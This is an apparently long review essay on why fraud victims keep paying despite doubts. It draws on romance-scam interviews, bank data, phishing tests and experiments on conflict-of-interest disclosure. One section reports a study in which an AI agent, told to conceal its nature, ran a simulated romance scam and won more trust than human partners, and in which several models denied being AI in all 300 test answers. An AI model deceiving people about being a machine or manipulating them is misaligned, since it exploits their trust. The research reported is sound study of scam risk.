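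Whitty also compares the scams to fruit machines, which keep people playing by showing them near-wins such as three lemons and an orange. A victim pays for a plane ticket, then hears that her partner has had an accident on the way to the airport. The story makes it seem that he almost came. His failure to arrive would otherwise be strong evidence of fraud, but because of the story, her estimate of *p* may hardly fall, and it may seem to her that they will meet if she makes one more payment.

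### What finally makes people recognise the fraud

*I knew it was a scam* (Cross, 2023) is based on 1,015 reports made to Scamwatch, an Australian reporting website, between July 2018 and July 2019 by people who had lost money to romance fraud. Cross sorted what made them recognise the fraud into five categories: a further request for money, something about the messages, something the offender did, a check the victim made, and being told by someone else.

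Further requests for money are a surprising item on this list, because they are also how the offender gets paid. They may be on it because the amounts tend to grow, and someone willing to risk £200 may not risk £5,000. A larger demand may also deepen the victim's doubts. The offender therefore risks losing the victim with every request, though one who starts small and has a good explanation ready can make many.

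Cross's reports are better evidence about recognising a fraud than about carrying on afterwards, because they come from people who had recognised it and decided to tell the authorities. Cross cites several estimates that victims report fewer than a third of frauds.

In Whitty's interviews, the police usually told victims they were being scammed. She found some of her interviewees through Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency, however, so her sample probably overrepresents people the police had contacted. Most of the victims told by police then went back to the same scam or to a new one. Some offenders returned posing as a policeman who could recover the money for a fee. Others admitted the fraud but said they had fallen in love with the victim while committing it.

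### From first doubt to the next payment

Linderman reports dated messages, so we can compare the explanations at different points in Jean Booth's case. In February, when she apologised for doubting Donnie and then paid him, her attachment to him and the social consequences of showing distrust both fit. Sunk cost fits less well, since they had been writing to each other for only about a month. By late April, she had already sent him money and was counting on his house, so sunk cost and the lack of an alternative had become plausible too. She paid then without getting the time-stamped photograph she had asked for, which suggests that her decision depended on something other than how honest she thought he was.

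Whitty and Buchanan (2015), in *The Online dating romance scam*, describe another woman, whom they call Vera, who stayed in contact with a scammer after the fraud came to light. The Serious Organised Crime Agency had told her that he was a criminal and asked her to stop talking to him. He then admitted that he had lied about who he was. She was furious but hid it from him, and she bought him a webcam so that she could look at him. They had spent three nights talking on it when the interviewer asked why she was still in contact.

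Vera first said that she wanted her money back. This sounds like the sunk cost effect, but money that you expect to recover is not sunk, and trying to get it back is reasonable if there is a real chance. When the interviewer told her there was no chance, Vera said she wanted to "get him, then". That would fit overconfidence, since she was proposing to outwit a man who had already deceived her. She did not say that she had really cared about him and would be "all alone again" until the interviewer asked whether it was hard to break off the relationship. An unmet need and a lack of alternatives best explain this part of her answer.

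Her last reason remained after the other two were gone, so it may have been the most important. But the interviewer had more or less suggested it to her, and she might have given a different reason if asked a different question.

In later interviews, Vera said she believed the man loved her and that she intended to send him more money. His confession may have helped convince her, because someone who has just admitted a damaging lie can seem honest about everything else. Because she now believed he loved her, paying him would not have been a clear case of relying on someone she suspected.

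Two of Whitty's other interviewees, whose cases are easier to interpret, said the relationship had mattered so much to them that they would pay for it to continue, even though they knew it was not real. One was a heterosexual man whom the police had already told that he had been writing to a male criminal. He knew the truth and still wanted the company, so neither suspicion nor hope of a payoff can explain his answer. The benefit *B*, which does not depend on honesty, is enough to explain it. However, both interviewees only said they would pay, which is weaker evidence than actually paying.

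### Paying after a warning from the bank

*Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examined 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms. In 42% of them, the victim gave the firm a misleading explanation. Some said they had met the fraudster in person, and one produced fabricated documents.

Victims who lie to the bank may have serious doubts or none, so the lie is not necessarily stronger evidence of half-knowledge than keeping quiet at home. The fraudster often influences what the victim says. Elisabeth Carter, who studies the language of fraud, said in an interview with Mastercard that offenders groom victims to lie to their banks and to see the banks as interfering. A victim who believes this may lie because she trusts the fraudster completely and thinks the bank is about to block a legitimate payment.

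Bank records also show how many times victims could have stopped paying. Customers of the British bank TSB made an average of 11 payments per romance fraud and lost an average of £7,500, or about £680 a payment, according to bank data reported by FF News. One victim in the FCA's review made 403 payments in a year and lost over £72,000. The records do not show which payments victims made after they began to have doubts.

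Some of the warnings in the FCA's cases worked. One bank employee sent a customer case studies of romance scams to compare with their own relationship. When the employee called later, the customer confirmed having suspicions, and the bank prevented further losses. Another firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. Other warnings failed, and firms told the FCA that even a visit from the police does not always end the fraudster's influence over a victim. One firm closed a customer's account after everything else had failed.

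The FCA looked only at cases in which the fraud had succeeded, so its review cannot show what share of warned customers go on paying. It would leave out a customer who cancelled the payment after one warning and never wrote to the fraudster again.

### Hindsight, shame and the people who left

Victims describe their doubts after learning that they were scammed. *Mapping Romance Fraud Research*, a review of 41 papers, notes that many victims recognised in hindsight that the fraudster had moved them off the dating site to isolate them. These victims were clear that they realised this later, but others may unintentionally date such a realisation too early.

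Shame could distort accounts in either direction, and we can't assume that the biases cancel out. Pride leads some victims to claim they always knew, and it may lead others to insist that the fraud was flawless so they don't have to admit they ignored the signs. Many of Whitty's interviewees had not told anyone else the whole story. One had cut off a close friend who called the relationship a scam, and was then too ashamed to tell her she had been right.

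Victims may also borrow their explanations from the scammers. The Exeter psychologists analysed 583 scam letters, emails and web pages, and found that 64% contained wording about losing out by not taking further action, which the psychologists classed as an appeal to sunk cost. When a victim says he paid because he had already spent so much, he may be describing his own motive or repeating an argument from the scam letter. The psychologists acknowledge that people might report whichever techniques scammers use most.

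People who agree to interviews are not typical of victims either. Fourteen of Whitty's 20 interviewees were women, although her earlier survey work found men were just as likely to fall for romance scams.

An even bigger problem is that the interviews lack people who had the same doubts and left. Suppose 1,000 people come to suspect an online partner, and 900 leave while 100 keep paying. If half of each group had hidden the relationship from their families, interviews with the payers would find 50 secretive people. Secrecy would seem to help explain why they stayed, even though it made no difference. Whitty interviewed four people who had lost nothing, but they are a poor comparison group. According to Whitty and Buchanan, they initially avoided a loss because they could not find the money.

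The FINRA Foundation (2021) came closer by interviewing 17 people whom fraudsters had approached, ten of whom lost money. Its findings are more about the beliefs people already held than about when they began to doubt or what ended the contact. People seemed more likely to lose money if they felt that authorities had power over them, saw wealth as a contest with winners and losers, were ashamed of not knowing things, or thought the world was just. One woman who had put money into a fake research project told the fraudsters she was pregnant, and was dismayed when they did not refund her. She had assumed that everyone has some moral limits, which made the investment feel safer than it was.

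*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) tested these four ideas in an online survey of 3,087 Americans, 19% of whom said they had lost money to a scam in the past year. Only one held up. Among the quarter of respondents who most strongly saw life as a contest with winners and losers, 25% reported a loss, compared with 14% of the quarter who saw it that way least. Attitudes to authority made no difference, and a rough measure of the third idea had already failed in a pilot. Belief in a just world was unrelated to losses, but people who strongly believed the world was unfair reported more of them, nearly the opposite of what the interviews had suggested.

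But DeLiema and colleagues also asked about beliefs after the losses, and note that being cheated may have changed people's views. Someone who has lost their savings to a fraudster has good reason to call the world unfair. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to recruit people before a fraud begins and ask them regularly what they think of the people they are writing to. The researchers would then have to decide whether to warn a participant who described an obvious scam, because a warning would change the outcome they were trying to observe.

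## Simulated scams and phishing tests

Interviews with victims leave out people who had the same doubts and backed out. Simulated scams include them because researchers choose whom to contact and can record every refusal. But to find people who act against their own suspicions, researchers also have to learn what each person suspected before responding, which is harder than counting replies.

### A call from an invented agency

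In late 2021, researchers in Chicago invented a government body, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and used its name to contact 644 people with an average age of 86 (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023, *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*). The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing, but nobody had told them that this contact was research. The researchers sent letters and emails, and a live agent telephoned each person up to twice. The agent mentioned unusual activity on a file connected to the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits and asked them to confirm some details.

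Of the 644 participants, 441 neither answered the phone nor called the agency. Another 97 spoke to the agent but were sceptical and gave no information. The remaining 106, or 16.4%, either showed no scepticism or gave information. About 12% of the whole sample shared personal information, and almost 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

None of the 97 sceptics disclosed anything, but this is weak evidence that suspicion protects people because it follows from how the researchers defined the groups. They counted refusing to give information as a sign of scepticism, and they put everyone who disclosed information in the last group, including anyone who first questioned the agent's motives and then gave in. Roughly 77 people disclosed something. The published figures don't show how many of them had doubts, so suspicion could have failed for anywhere from none of the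 doubters to 44% of them (77 of 174, if everyone who disclosed had doubts).

The sceptics scored about the same as the others on a measure of general trust. They knew more about finance than those who went along with the agent, and fewer of them had dementia. The difference in financial knowledge was no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues left out people with dementia.

The agent also did not try to overcome the sceptics' doubts. When a woman in Whitty's interviews questioned a general's choice of airline, the fraudster had an explanation ready. Some of the 97 might have given in to a caller who answered their doubts in this way, or who claimed to be from a real agency.

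### Prize letters by post

The Exeter psychologists posted 10,000 simulated prize letters for the Office of Fair Trading study, each with a questionnaire and a prepaid envelope. Half the recipients could see immediately that the letter was research. The other half first saw an apparently real prize offer and found the explanation only if they opened it. The mock scam attracted more attention, bringing 525 usable replies compared with 422 for the letter openly presented as research.

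About 15% of those who replied said they had responded to a scam before. In both versions, these people were more interested in the offer than other respondents and disliked it less, but still thought they were fairly unlikely to respond to such a letter. The sunk cost effect does not explain their interest, because they had never paid this sender anything. They may like prize draws, or be easier to persuade in general.

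The larger prize increased stated interest only when people knew from the start that the letter was research, and then mostly among those who had responded to a scam before. When the letter first looked real, interest depended on the combination of official markings and wording meant to excite the reader, and it was highest when a letter had both or neither. The psychologists admit that this pattern is unclear, but they think the version that first looked real is the better guide to how people treat real scams.

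If they are right, a victim who says the size of the prize tempted him may be mistaken. The man who sent £12 hoping to get £5,800 might have given the reason that made the most sense to him afterwards, rather than the one that motivated him at the time.

This weakens the interview evidence for long-odds gambling, but people could still be gambling in this way. Someone who sees a 5% chance that the prize is genuine would value a £1,000 prize at £50 and a £100,000 prize at £5,000. Both values exceed a £12 stake, so the person might answer both letters. The experiment is also limited because fewer than one in ten recipients replied, and even those who first saw a prize offer knew it was research by the time they filled in the questionnaire.

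### Answering a letter judged to be a scam

Several experiments have asked people both what they thought of a scam letter and whether they would respond. *Call to Claim your Prize*, by Wood, Liu and colleagues, reports two of them. In the first, 211 Americans read a letter online telling them to call an "activation number" to claim a prize. The researchers based the letter on 25 real scam letters. They expected 5–10% of participants to show interest, but 49% were at least somewhat willing to call. When asked about the risks, 61% said the letter might be a scam. Those figures add up to 110%, so at least 10% of participants must have both been willing to call and said it might be a scam.

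Mentioning a scam when asked about risks is weak evidence of suspicion, because the question prompts people to think of one. When the researchers asked about benefits, 63.5% of participants thought the offer was legitimate, so at least 24% of the sample must have described it as both legitimate and possibly a scam. Some may have been torn, while others may just have been giving the kind of answer that each question seemed to call for.

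In the second experiment, 291 people read a similar letter that asked for no fee, $5 or $100. 26% showed some willingness to respond and 58% noted that it was likely a scam, so the two groups may not have overlapped. Asking for a fee made people less willing to respond, but $100 deterred them hardly more than $5. The amount should matter to someone weighing the odds, because the chance of winning a $50,000 prize needed to break even rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Perhaps any request for money made the letter look more like a fraud.

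In The Conversation's *Why are there so many suckers?*, Stacey Wood compares these scams to unofficial lotteries, with a low cost of entry and a high chance of failure. She adds that people overestimate their ability to back out if the offer turns out to be a scam. People who rightly doubt the letter may therefore still underestimate how much they could lose by answering it, since scammers keep pursuing anyone who replies.

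The clearest evidence comes from *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* (2021), in which Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues asked 701 people directly whether a letter promising $500,000 was genuine or a scam. Three-quarters judged it a scam, yet 43% of the whole sample were willing to consider calling. At most 25% of the sample could be people who thought the letter was genuine and would consider calling, so at least 18% judged it a scam and would still consider it, which is nearly a quarter of those who judged it a scam.

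The order of the questions leaves some doubt about whether participants who were willing to call already suspected the letter. They said whether they would call before they judged whether it was genuine. In between, they answered questions about how easily they fell for scams and whether they had ever been defrauded, which could have made some of them suspicious for the first time. To be sure, the researchers would have had to ask about suspicion first, which might have made participants less willing to call.

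People who tended to dwell on missed opportunities were more willing to call, which fits the earlier interviewee's worry about always wondering whether the money had been real. But willingness depended most on how large people thought the benefits were. Once Nolte and colleagues accounted for perceived benefits, risks and other characteristics, believing the letter was genuine no longer made a significant difference.

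In *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams*, Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021) reported a similar result from 210 people who rated five messages about the pandemic, four of them fraudulent. Perceived benefit and risk predicted willingness to act more strongly than perceived genuineness did, although perceived genuineness was also a predictor.

Despite this result, people may still care a good deal about whether an offer is honest. Someone who thinks a prize is imaginary will probably say that calling about it has little benefit. In the condition for continuing, that rating is closer to *pG*, the prize multiplied by the chance of getting it, than to *G* alone. Asking how much the prize would be worth if it were real would separate the two.

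### Why stated intentions are weaker evidence

Ticking "somewhat likely" on a questionnaire is easier than making a real call, which takes time and might be embarrassing. Participants also knew they were taking part in a study, and Wood and colleagues suspect that the university's involvement made their letter more credible. However, interest was also high in a follow-up experiment, where Wood (2024) found that 38% of participants had some intention of contacting the scammers.

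Behaviour can differ greatly from stated intentions. When Yu and colleagues emailed 223 of their participants, 143 opened the message and eight clicked the link. The people emailed were much older than the online volunteers and received a threat rather than a prize offer, so the gap does not measure how much people overstate their intentions. People may also understate their intentions, since few like to picture themselves falling for a scam. If the mailing experiment's finding on prize size is correct, stated intentions can mislead researchers about which features of a scam work as well as how many people will respond.

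### Reasons for clicking

Phishing messages try to get people to open a harmful link or attachment, or to type in their login details. Organisations often send their staff harmless imitations, and a server can record who clicks. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, sent 1,255 people, most of them students at German universities, a link supposedly to photographs of a New Year's Eve party. The sender was an invented person with a common German name, who asked recipients not to share the pictures with anyone who had not been there. The link led only to a page saying "access denied". The click rate was 20% for messages sent by email and 42.5% for those sent on Facebook.

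When the researchers later asked for reasons, the most common among the 117 people who said they had clicked was curiosity, at 34%. These people knew that the pictures could not be meant for them but wanted to see them anyway. They doubted that the message had reached the right person, which is different from suspecting a trick, and many may have thought they were only being nosy. Another 27% said the message fitted their own New Year's celebrations, and 16% thought they knew the sender, so most of these people probably had no suspicion to overcome.

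Two smaller groups are closer to true cases. Thirteen people had trusted their software or the university's network to keep them safe, including one who "knew that my Kaspersky [antivirus program] will protect me". They had apparently considered the danger and decided that *L* was small. Eight others had been afraid that a stranger had pictures of them. One of them felt unsafe about clicking, but was more afraid about the pictures. Ignoring the message also had a downside for that person, who would have gone on worrying.

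By comparison, 250 of the 502 people who said they had not clicked gave suspicion of fraud as a reason. In this survey, far more people seem to have avoided clicking because they were suspicious than clicked despite it. But the comparison is rough, because the server recorded clicks from 313 people and only 117 reported clicking. Many of the others did not answer the survey, and some who did may have forgotten or preferred not to say.

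Benenson and colleagues warn that the reasons people give are not always the real ones, and their own results illustrate this. Facebook users clicked twice as often as email users, but the two groups gave similar reasons. Few people mentioned whatever caused the difference. It may have been a difference between the people in the two groups, because the researchers recruited them separately and at different universities.

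*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an earlier field test that gives better evidence about curiosity, because it did not rely on people explaining their behaviour afterwards. Researchers measured participants' personality traits and sent them a simulated phishing email two weeks later. People who were more curious or more willing to take risks clicked more often. Trust and distrust had no significant effect on their own, though they may matter when the email comes from a known source.

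People can usually find the warning signs once they know an email is fake. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), 102 participants each looked again at four phishing emails after learning the truth, and they found something suspicious in all but 25 of the 408. This shows that they knew what to look for, but they may not have noticed it the first time. In 94 cases, people said they had fallen for an email because they trusted the sender. In 84 of those, they had spent two seconds or less reading the sender's details, which is long enough to recognise a name but not to check an unfamiliar address.

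Others look for signs of fraud and miss them. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a phishing test in a large organisation. Afterwards, 34 employees who had entered data on the fake page answered a questionnaire, and only one admitted to not scrutinising the email. Some had looked for spelling mistakes, which are a poor test now that AI can write the message, and internal addresses seem to have reassured people. If their accounts are accurate, they checked the email and wrongly decided it was safe, so they were not acting against their doubts.

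Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, observed 14 people in their normal work setting. Those who fell for the phishing email did not tell anyone. The prize-draw victims were also secretive, but before their mistake rather than after it. Embarrassment could therefore explain the silence in Distler's study, even if those people had not doubted the email earlier.

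### A week of messages from an AI

Phishing tests usually end with a click, but a romance scam can last for months. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the early part of a romance-baiting scam over seven days. In this type of scam, scammers build friendship or affection before steering the victim to a fraudulent investment. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders from scam operations about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies.

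Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing that both were human. One was a person the researchers had trained for six hours. The other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers added typing delays and small spelling mistakes to the agent's messages. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

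Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They rated the AI higher than the human partners on an overall trust score (p = 0.007), and the gap was clearest for emotional trust. The AI's lead on reliability was not statistically significant. About ten participants (46%) installed the app the AI recommended, and about four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners were also not experienced scammers, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

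The trial does not show how often people comply despite suspicion, because Gressel and colleagues did not measure suspicion during the week. Some participants reported brief doubts about whether the AI was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. One asked their partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and "once he said he's typing in between his work projects I believed him". This participant had stopped doubting, so the trust that followed came from successful deception. The doubt was also about whether the partner was human, and a person can suspect that they are talking to a machine without thinking it means them harm.

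Asking the agent whether it was an AI did not help, because the researchers had instructed it to hide this. They later gave similar instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times per question. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 answers.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. They may have been suspicious all along, but Gressel and colleagues think it more likely that participants reinterpreted in hindsight oddities they had earlier explained away. The question was also much easier by then, because participants knew that one of their two partners was a machine and only had to choose which.

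## Laboratory experiments on distrusted advice

Simulated scams rarely show what people suspected before they responded. Laboratory researchers can avoid this problem by creating the suspicion themselves. They tell some participants that an adviser profits from misleading them, tell others nothing, and compare what the two groups do.

### Taking the worse prize

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, report six experiments on distrusted advice. For the first, they recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, the chooser, who would roll one of two dice for a prize. Die A offered a $20 Amazon voucher, two $5 gift cards and some snacks. Die B offered three $5 gift cards and some snacks. In a pilot, 98% of people preferred A.

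Each adviser recommended one of two prize dice, A or B, to a chooser. Among advisers who would get their own roll whichever die the chooser took, 93% recommended A. Most of the others, who would get a roll only if the chooser took B, recommended B. The adviser gave the chooser a form with the recommendation and a list of every prize on both dice, then watched the chooser decide. In the disclosure group, advisers also had to write on the form that they would get nothing if the chooser took A, "so it is in my interest that you choose die B".

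The share of choosers who took B rose from 53% when advisers recommended it without mentioning their interest in it to 81% when they disclosed that interest. Yet disclosure lowered trust. On a five-point scale, choosers' agreement that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86. Their agreement that turning down the advice was or would be uncomfortable rose from 2.57 to 3.14, and they were less pleased with their choice.

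Choosers could read the prizes, so they did not need to trust anybody. Counting only the vouchers and gift cards, a roll of A was worth $5 on average and a roll of B $2.50. A chooser who took B gave up about $2.50 to give a stranger a roll worth up to $5, which a generous person might do gladly. Sah and colleagues doubt that generosity explains the result, because people who heard the disclosure seemed to like their advisers slightly less. Their later experiments are better evidence because they kept the adviser's gain the same and changed who told the chooser about it or who was watching. The table shows how many choosers took B after their adviser recommended it.

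| Experiment | Chooser unaware of the conflict | Adviser disclosed it | Someone else disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original prizes | 53% | 81% | – |
| 2. Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | – |
| 3. Disclosure by the researchers | – | 84% | 52% |
| 4. The same, varying what the adviser knew | – | 92% | 72% if the adviser knew the chooser had been told; 47% if not |
| 5. Choice in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% | – |
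| 5. The same choosers after the adviser left | 28% | 50% | – |
| 5. Choice in private from the start | 15% | 59% | – |
| 6. One prize on each die known only to the adviser | 64% | 87% | – |

Choosers trusted the adviser about as little when the warning came in a note from the researchers as when the adviser gave it in person, but far fewer of them took the worse die. They found it easiest to refuse when the note said that the adviser did not know about the warning. Of those who took the worse die in front of an adviser who had disclosed, 43% switched to the better one when they could choose again alone.

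Even among people who chose in private from the start, disclosure raised compliance from 15% to 59%. Advisers in that experiment received a $5 voucher by email if the chooser took B, so they would eventually learn the choice. Some choosers may have felt bad about denying them the voucher, although they were alone when they chose.

The average trust rating of 2.86 in the first experiment is barely below the middle of the scale, so the people who took B may have been the ones who still trusted their advisers. The fifth experiment gives stronger evidence that people took advice from advisers they distrusted. Among choosers whose adviser disclosed the conflict and recommended B, the average trust rating was 1.67. Since the lowest possible rating was 1, at most a third of them could have given 3 or more. About 74% of them took B at first, so at least 40% must have both distrusted the adviser and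 taken the bad advice. If we count only final choices, the minimum is about a fifth.

These people nearly meet the test for a true case, although they rated their trust after choosing, and some may have exaggerated their distrust or discomfort to explain a poor choice. They also lost very little. Disclosure still more than doubled compliance in the second experiment, where choosing B cost people about $5 on average, but that is far less than the sums Jean Booth sent.

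### Favours and accusations

Sah and colleagues use the term "panhandler effect" for people's reluctance to deny the adviser a benefit. They compare it to the behaviour of people who give money to a beggar when asked but would rather have crossed the street to avoid him. Insinuation anxiety probably mattered less in the dice experiments, because the advice was so plainly self-serving that refusing it implied no new accusation.

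The same three researchers later ran four experiments to separate the two pressures, using advice that could have been good. In the largest, 785 people listened to a recording of a doctor who recommended either an early colonoscopy or surgery at a distant centre. Some also heard him say he would earn money from it. Those people agreed more that they worried the doctor would feel accused of bias (2.73 versus 2.28 on a five-point scale) and less that they wanted to help him (2.70 versus 3.10). Since the two ratings moved in opposite directions, they can't be measuring the same thing.

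But the participants imagining themselves as patients said they would be less likely to follow the doctor's advice after he disclosed his interest, and less likely still if a receptionist gave them the same information on a sheet. In the other two medical experiments, disclosure lowered stated compliance in one and made no clear difference in the other. Insinuation anxiety seems to be real, but in these experiments distrust affected stated compliance at least as strongly.

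People imagining a consultation may underestimate how awkward it would be to refuse a real doctor, so the fourth experiment took place face to face, on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man in business casual clothes paid 253 passengers for completing a short survey, letting them choose between $5 in cash and a lottery that paid $4.72 on average. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a small bonus if they picked it, 42% did.

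This shows that disclosure can increase compliance when people make real choices, but it is weak evidence about why. Insinuation anxiety rose slightly, just short of statistical significance, and the panhandler effect did not rise significantly either. Almost all the extra compliance came from women, whose rate was 15% without disclosure and 47% with it, while the rate for men was 32% without it and 29% with it. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and they suggest that women may have expected more of the adviser or felt that he had more authority over them. The lottery also cost passengers only 28 cents on average, so some may just have been content to let the adviser have his bonus.

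### When disclosure reassures people

Admitting a bias can also make an adviser more persuasive by raising trust. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust and treatment*, studied recordings of surgeons talking to men with early prostate cancer, for whom surgery and radiation were both reasonable options. When surgeons volunteered that they were biased towards surgery, 71% of their patients had it, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients.

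The surgeons who admitted a bias also recommended surgery more strongly, so the admission may explain only part of this gap. In a randomised experiment, about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon, and 74% chose surgery when he admitted his bias, compared with 65% when he did not. The men who heard the admission also trusted his expertise more. Saying "I'm a surgeon, so I'm biased" reminds a patient of the speaker's expertise, which disclosing a referral fee does not do.

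How closely people attend to a disclosure also matters. In another set of experiments, young adults read a blog post praising a website for finding flats. The post was more persuasive when it carried a notice, in large bold type, that the website had paid the blogger, and fewer than half of those who saw the notice could recall it. Asking readers to write down their thoughts about the notice made the post somewhat less persuasive, but it was often still at least as persuasive as the version with no notice. These readers had seen a warning without becoming suspicious, so their behaviour can't explain why people keep relying on a source they do suspect.

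People sometimes understand a disclosure but don't act on it. In a trial with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, some received a letter before their appointment saying that their doctor had financial ties to industry worth at least $20,000. Afterwards, 57% of them knew about the ties, yet they trusted their doctors as much as other patients did and missed no more appointments. Because the disclosure came by letter, they didn't face the social pressure of hearing it in person. They may have judged, perhaps correctly, that their doctor was still the best available.

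### When disclosure protects people

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. In one, people played several rounds with the same adviser and saw after each round whether the advice had been false. In another, they could penalise an adviser who had given bad advice. Disclosure also helped when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first.

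Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. The advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true answer, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying, and the computer punished liars automatically. A patient who recovers slowly can't tell whether the doctor's advice was corrupt, mistaken or the best available. Cain is defending his own earlier experiments, but the objection is a good one for medicine. It is weaker for fraud, where the source is usually lying on purpose. The main obstacle for a victim of romance fraud is that proof of the lie comes only after many payments.

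In Cain's earlier work, players estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, who could examine the jar closely and earned more when the players overestimated. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, disclosing this incentive made the advisers exaggerate much more. The players expected some exaggeration but badly underestimated it, so they did worse with the disclosure than without it. A later replication with house prices also found that disclosure made the advice more biased, but found little or no effect on the people receiving it.

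Disclosure may do more good by changing which conflicts advisers accept. In the three experiments in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare*, which used real money, advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one. But Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that disclosure can harm honest advisers. Across six experiments with 1,766 participants, it lowered trust in advisers who had given good advice, even when participants had all the information they needed to judge the advice themselves.

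### Trusting a stranger who will probably keep the money

The pressure to show trust does not depend on disclosure. In an experiment by David Dunning and colleagues (2014), which Medical News Today describes, students could keep $5 or hand it to an anonymous stranger. If they handed it over, the stranger received $20 and could keep it all or give $10 back. On average, the students estimated a 37% chance of getting $10 back. At those odds, handing over the $5 would return an average of only $3.70, but 67% did it.

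Other students played a version in which the stranger had to flip a coin to decide whether to return the $10. This was a better bet, worth $5 on average, but only 44% took it. Students were more willing to rely on a person who they thought would probably keep the money than on a coin that gave them an even chance.

The average of 37% hides some variation. Even with that average, up to 74% of the students could have thought the odds were at least even, so everyone who handed over the money could have expected to gain from it. That would require most of the others to have been almost certain of losing, which seems unlikely. A further experiment, reported by Medical Xpress (2014), offered students all three options. Of these students, 54% let the stranger decide, 24% kept the money and 22% asked for the coin flip. If they were as pessimistic as the first group, many of them passed up the better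 odds of the coin flip.

Dunning thinks people feel they ought to trust others, and feel anxious or guilty if they don't. By asking for the coin, they would be telling the stranger that they don't think he or she is honest. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, still argue that a social norm drives much of this behaviour. Critics reply that if trusting strangers were a general norm, people would punish those who broke it, and experiments have found that they do not. They also point out that anyone who always obeyed such a norm would be easy to exploit. But a person can feel guilty about something that nobody else would punish, and swindlers do exploit people's reluctance to show distrust, as Donnie did with Jean Booth.

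This guilt is part of *C*, the cost of leaving, in the condition for continuing. Unlike the pressure in the dice experiments, it seems to arise even without an audience, since the students and the strangers never learned each other's identities. A private way to refuse might therefore help less than the dice experiments suggest.

### Influence without trust

People can also act on information from a source they have stopped believing. Cain and Banker point to research in which advice affected people's judgement even though they knew it was random. In the best-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The number plainly had no connection to the United Nations, but the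 median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

People often continue to be influenced by a claim after it has been retracted. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a cupboard had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when asked, for example, why there had been so much smoke. They did this less if the correction came with another explanation for the fire, such as evidence of arson. Without one, people seem to keep using the false claim because nothing else explains what happened. The false report in this experiment was an honest mistake, so the results don't show how much influence a claim keeps when people learn that someone lied to them.

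People are often unaware of such influence, so they do not try to correct for it. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish adverts that quoted real experts from adverts that used actors or celebrities posing as experts. The students tended to think that adverts influenced other people more than themselves. The lesson made them more resistant if the researchers had first shown them that a misleading advert had just fooled them. Merely telling them they were vulnerable did much less. This supports the idea that overconfidence leaves people open to influence, though the students had no continuing relationship with a source they suspected.

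### The dissonance account

Many popular explanations of why people stay with a deceiver rely on cognitive dissonance. On this account, a woman who has sent money to a man she doubts cannot undo the payment, so she eases her discomfort by changing her mind about him. She would be most likely to do this if she paid freely, because if someone had forced her, she could blame that person.

The classic test of this idea asks people to write an essay against their own opinion. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated it with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, the essay argued for raising the students' own tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse, and simply told a second group to write it. A third group, also free to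 refuse, wrote about other university policies instead.

Students who were reminded that they could refuse felt much freer to decline, but the reminder made no difference to their opinions. Support for the policy rose by 1.00 point among those who were reminded, 0.97 among those who were simply instructed, and 0.47 among those who wrote about something else. In the original 1983 experiment, choice had a very large effect, but each group contained only ten people.

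The results support part of the theory. Students who argued against their own view did move towards the position they had defended, and they reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the third group. But among students who were free to refuse, those who felt the most discomfort ended up less favourable to the policy, which does not fit well with the claim that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they did not design the study to test it. The students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments, which would not require discomfort. A romance fraud victim who explains to her sister why a soldier can't use his own bank account might persuade herself in the same way.

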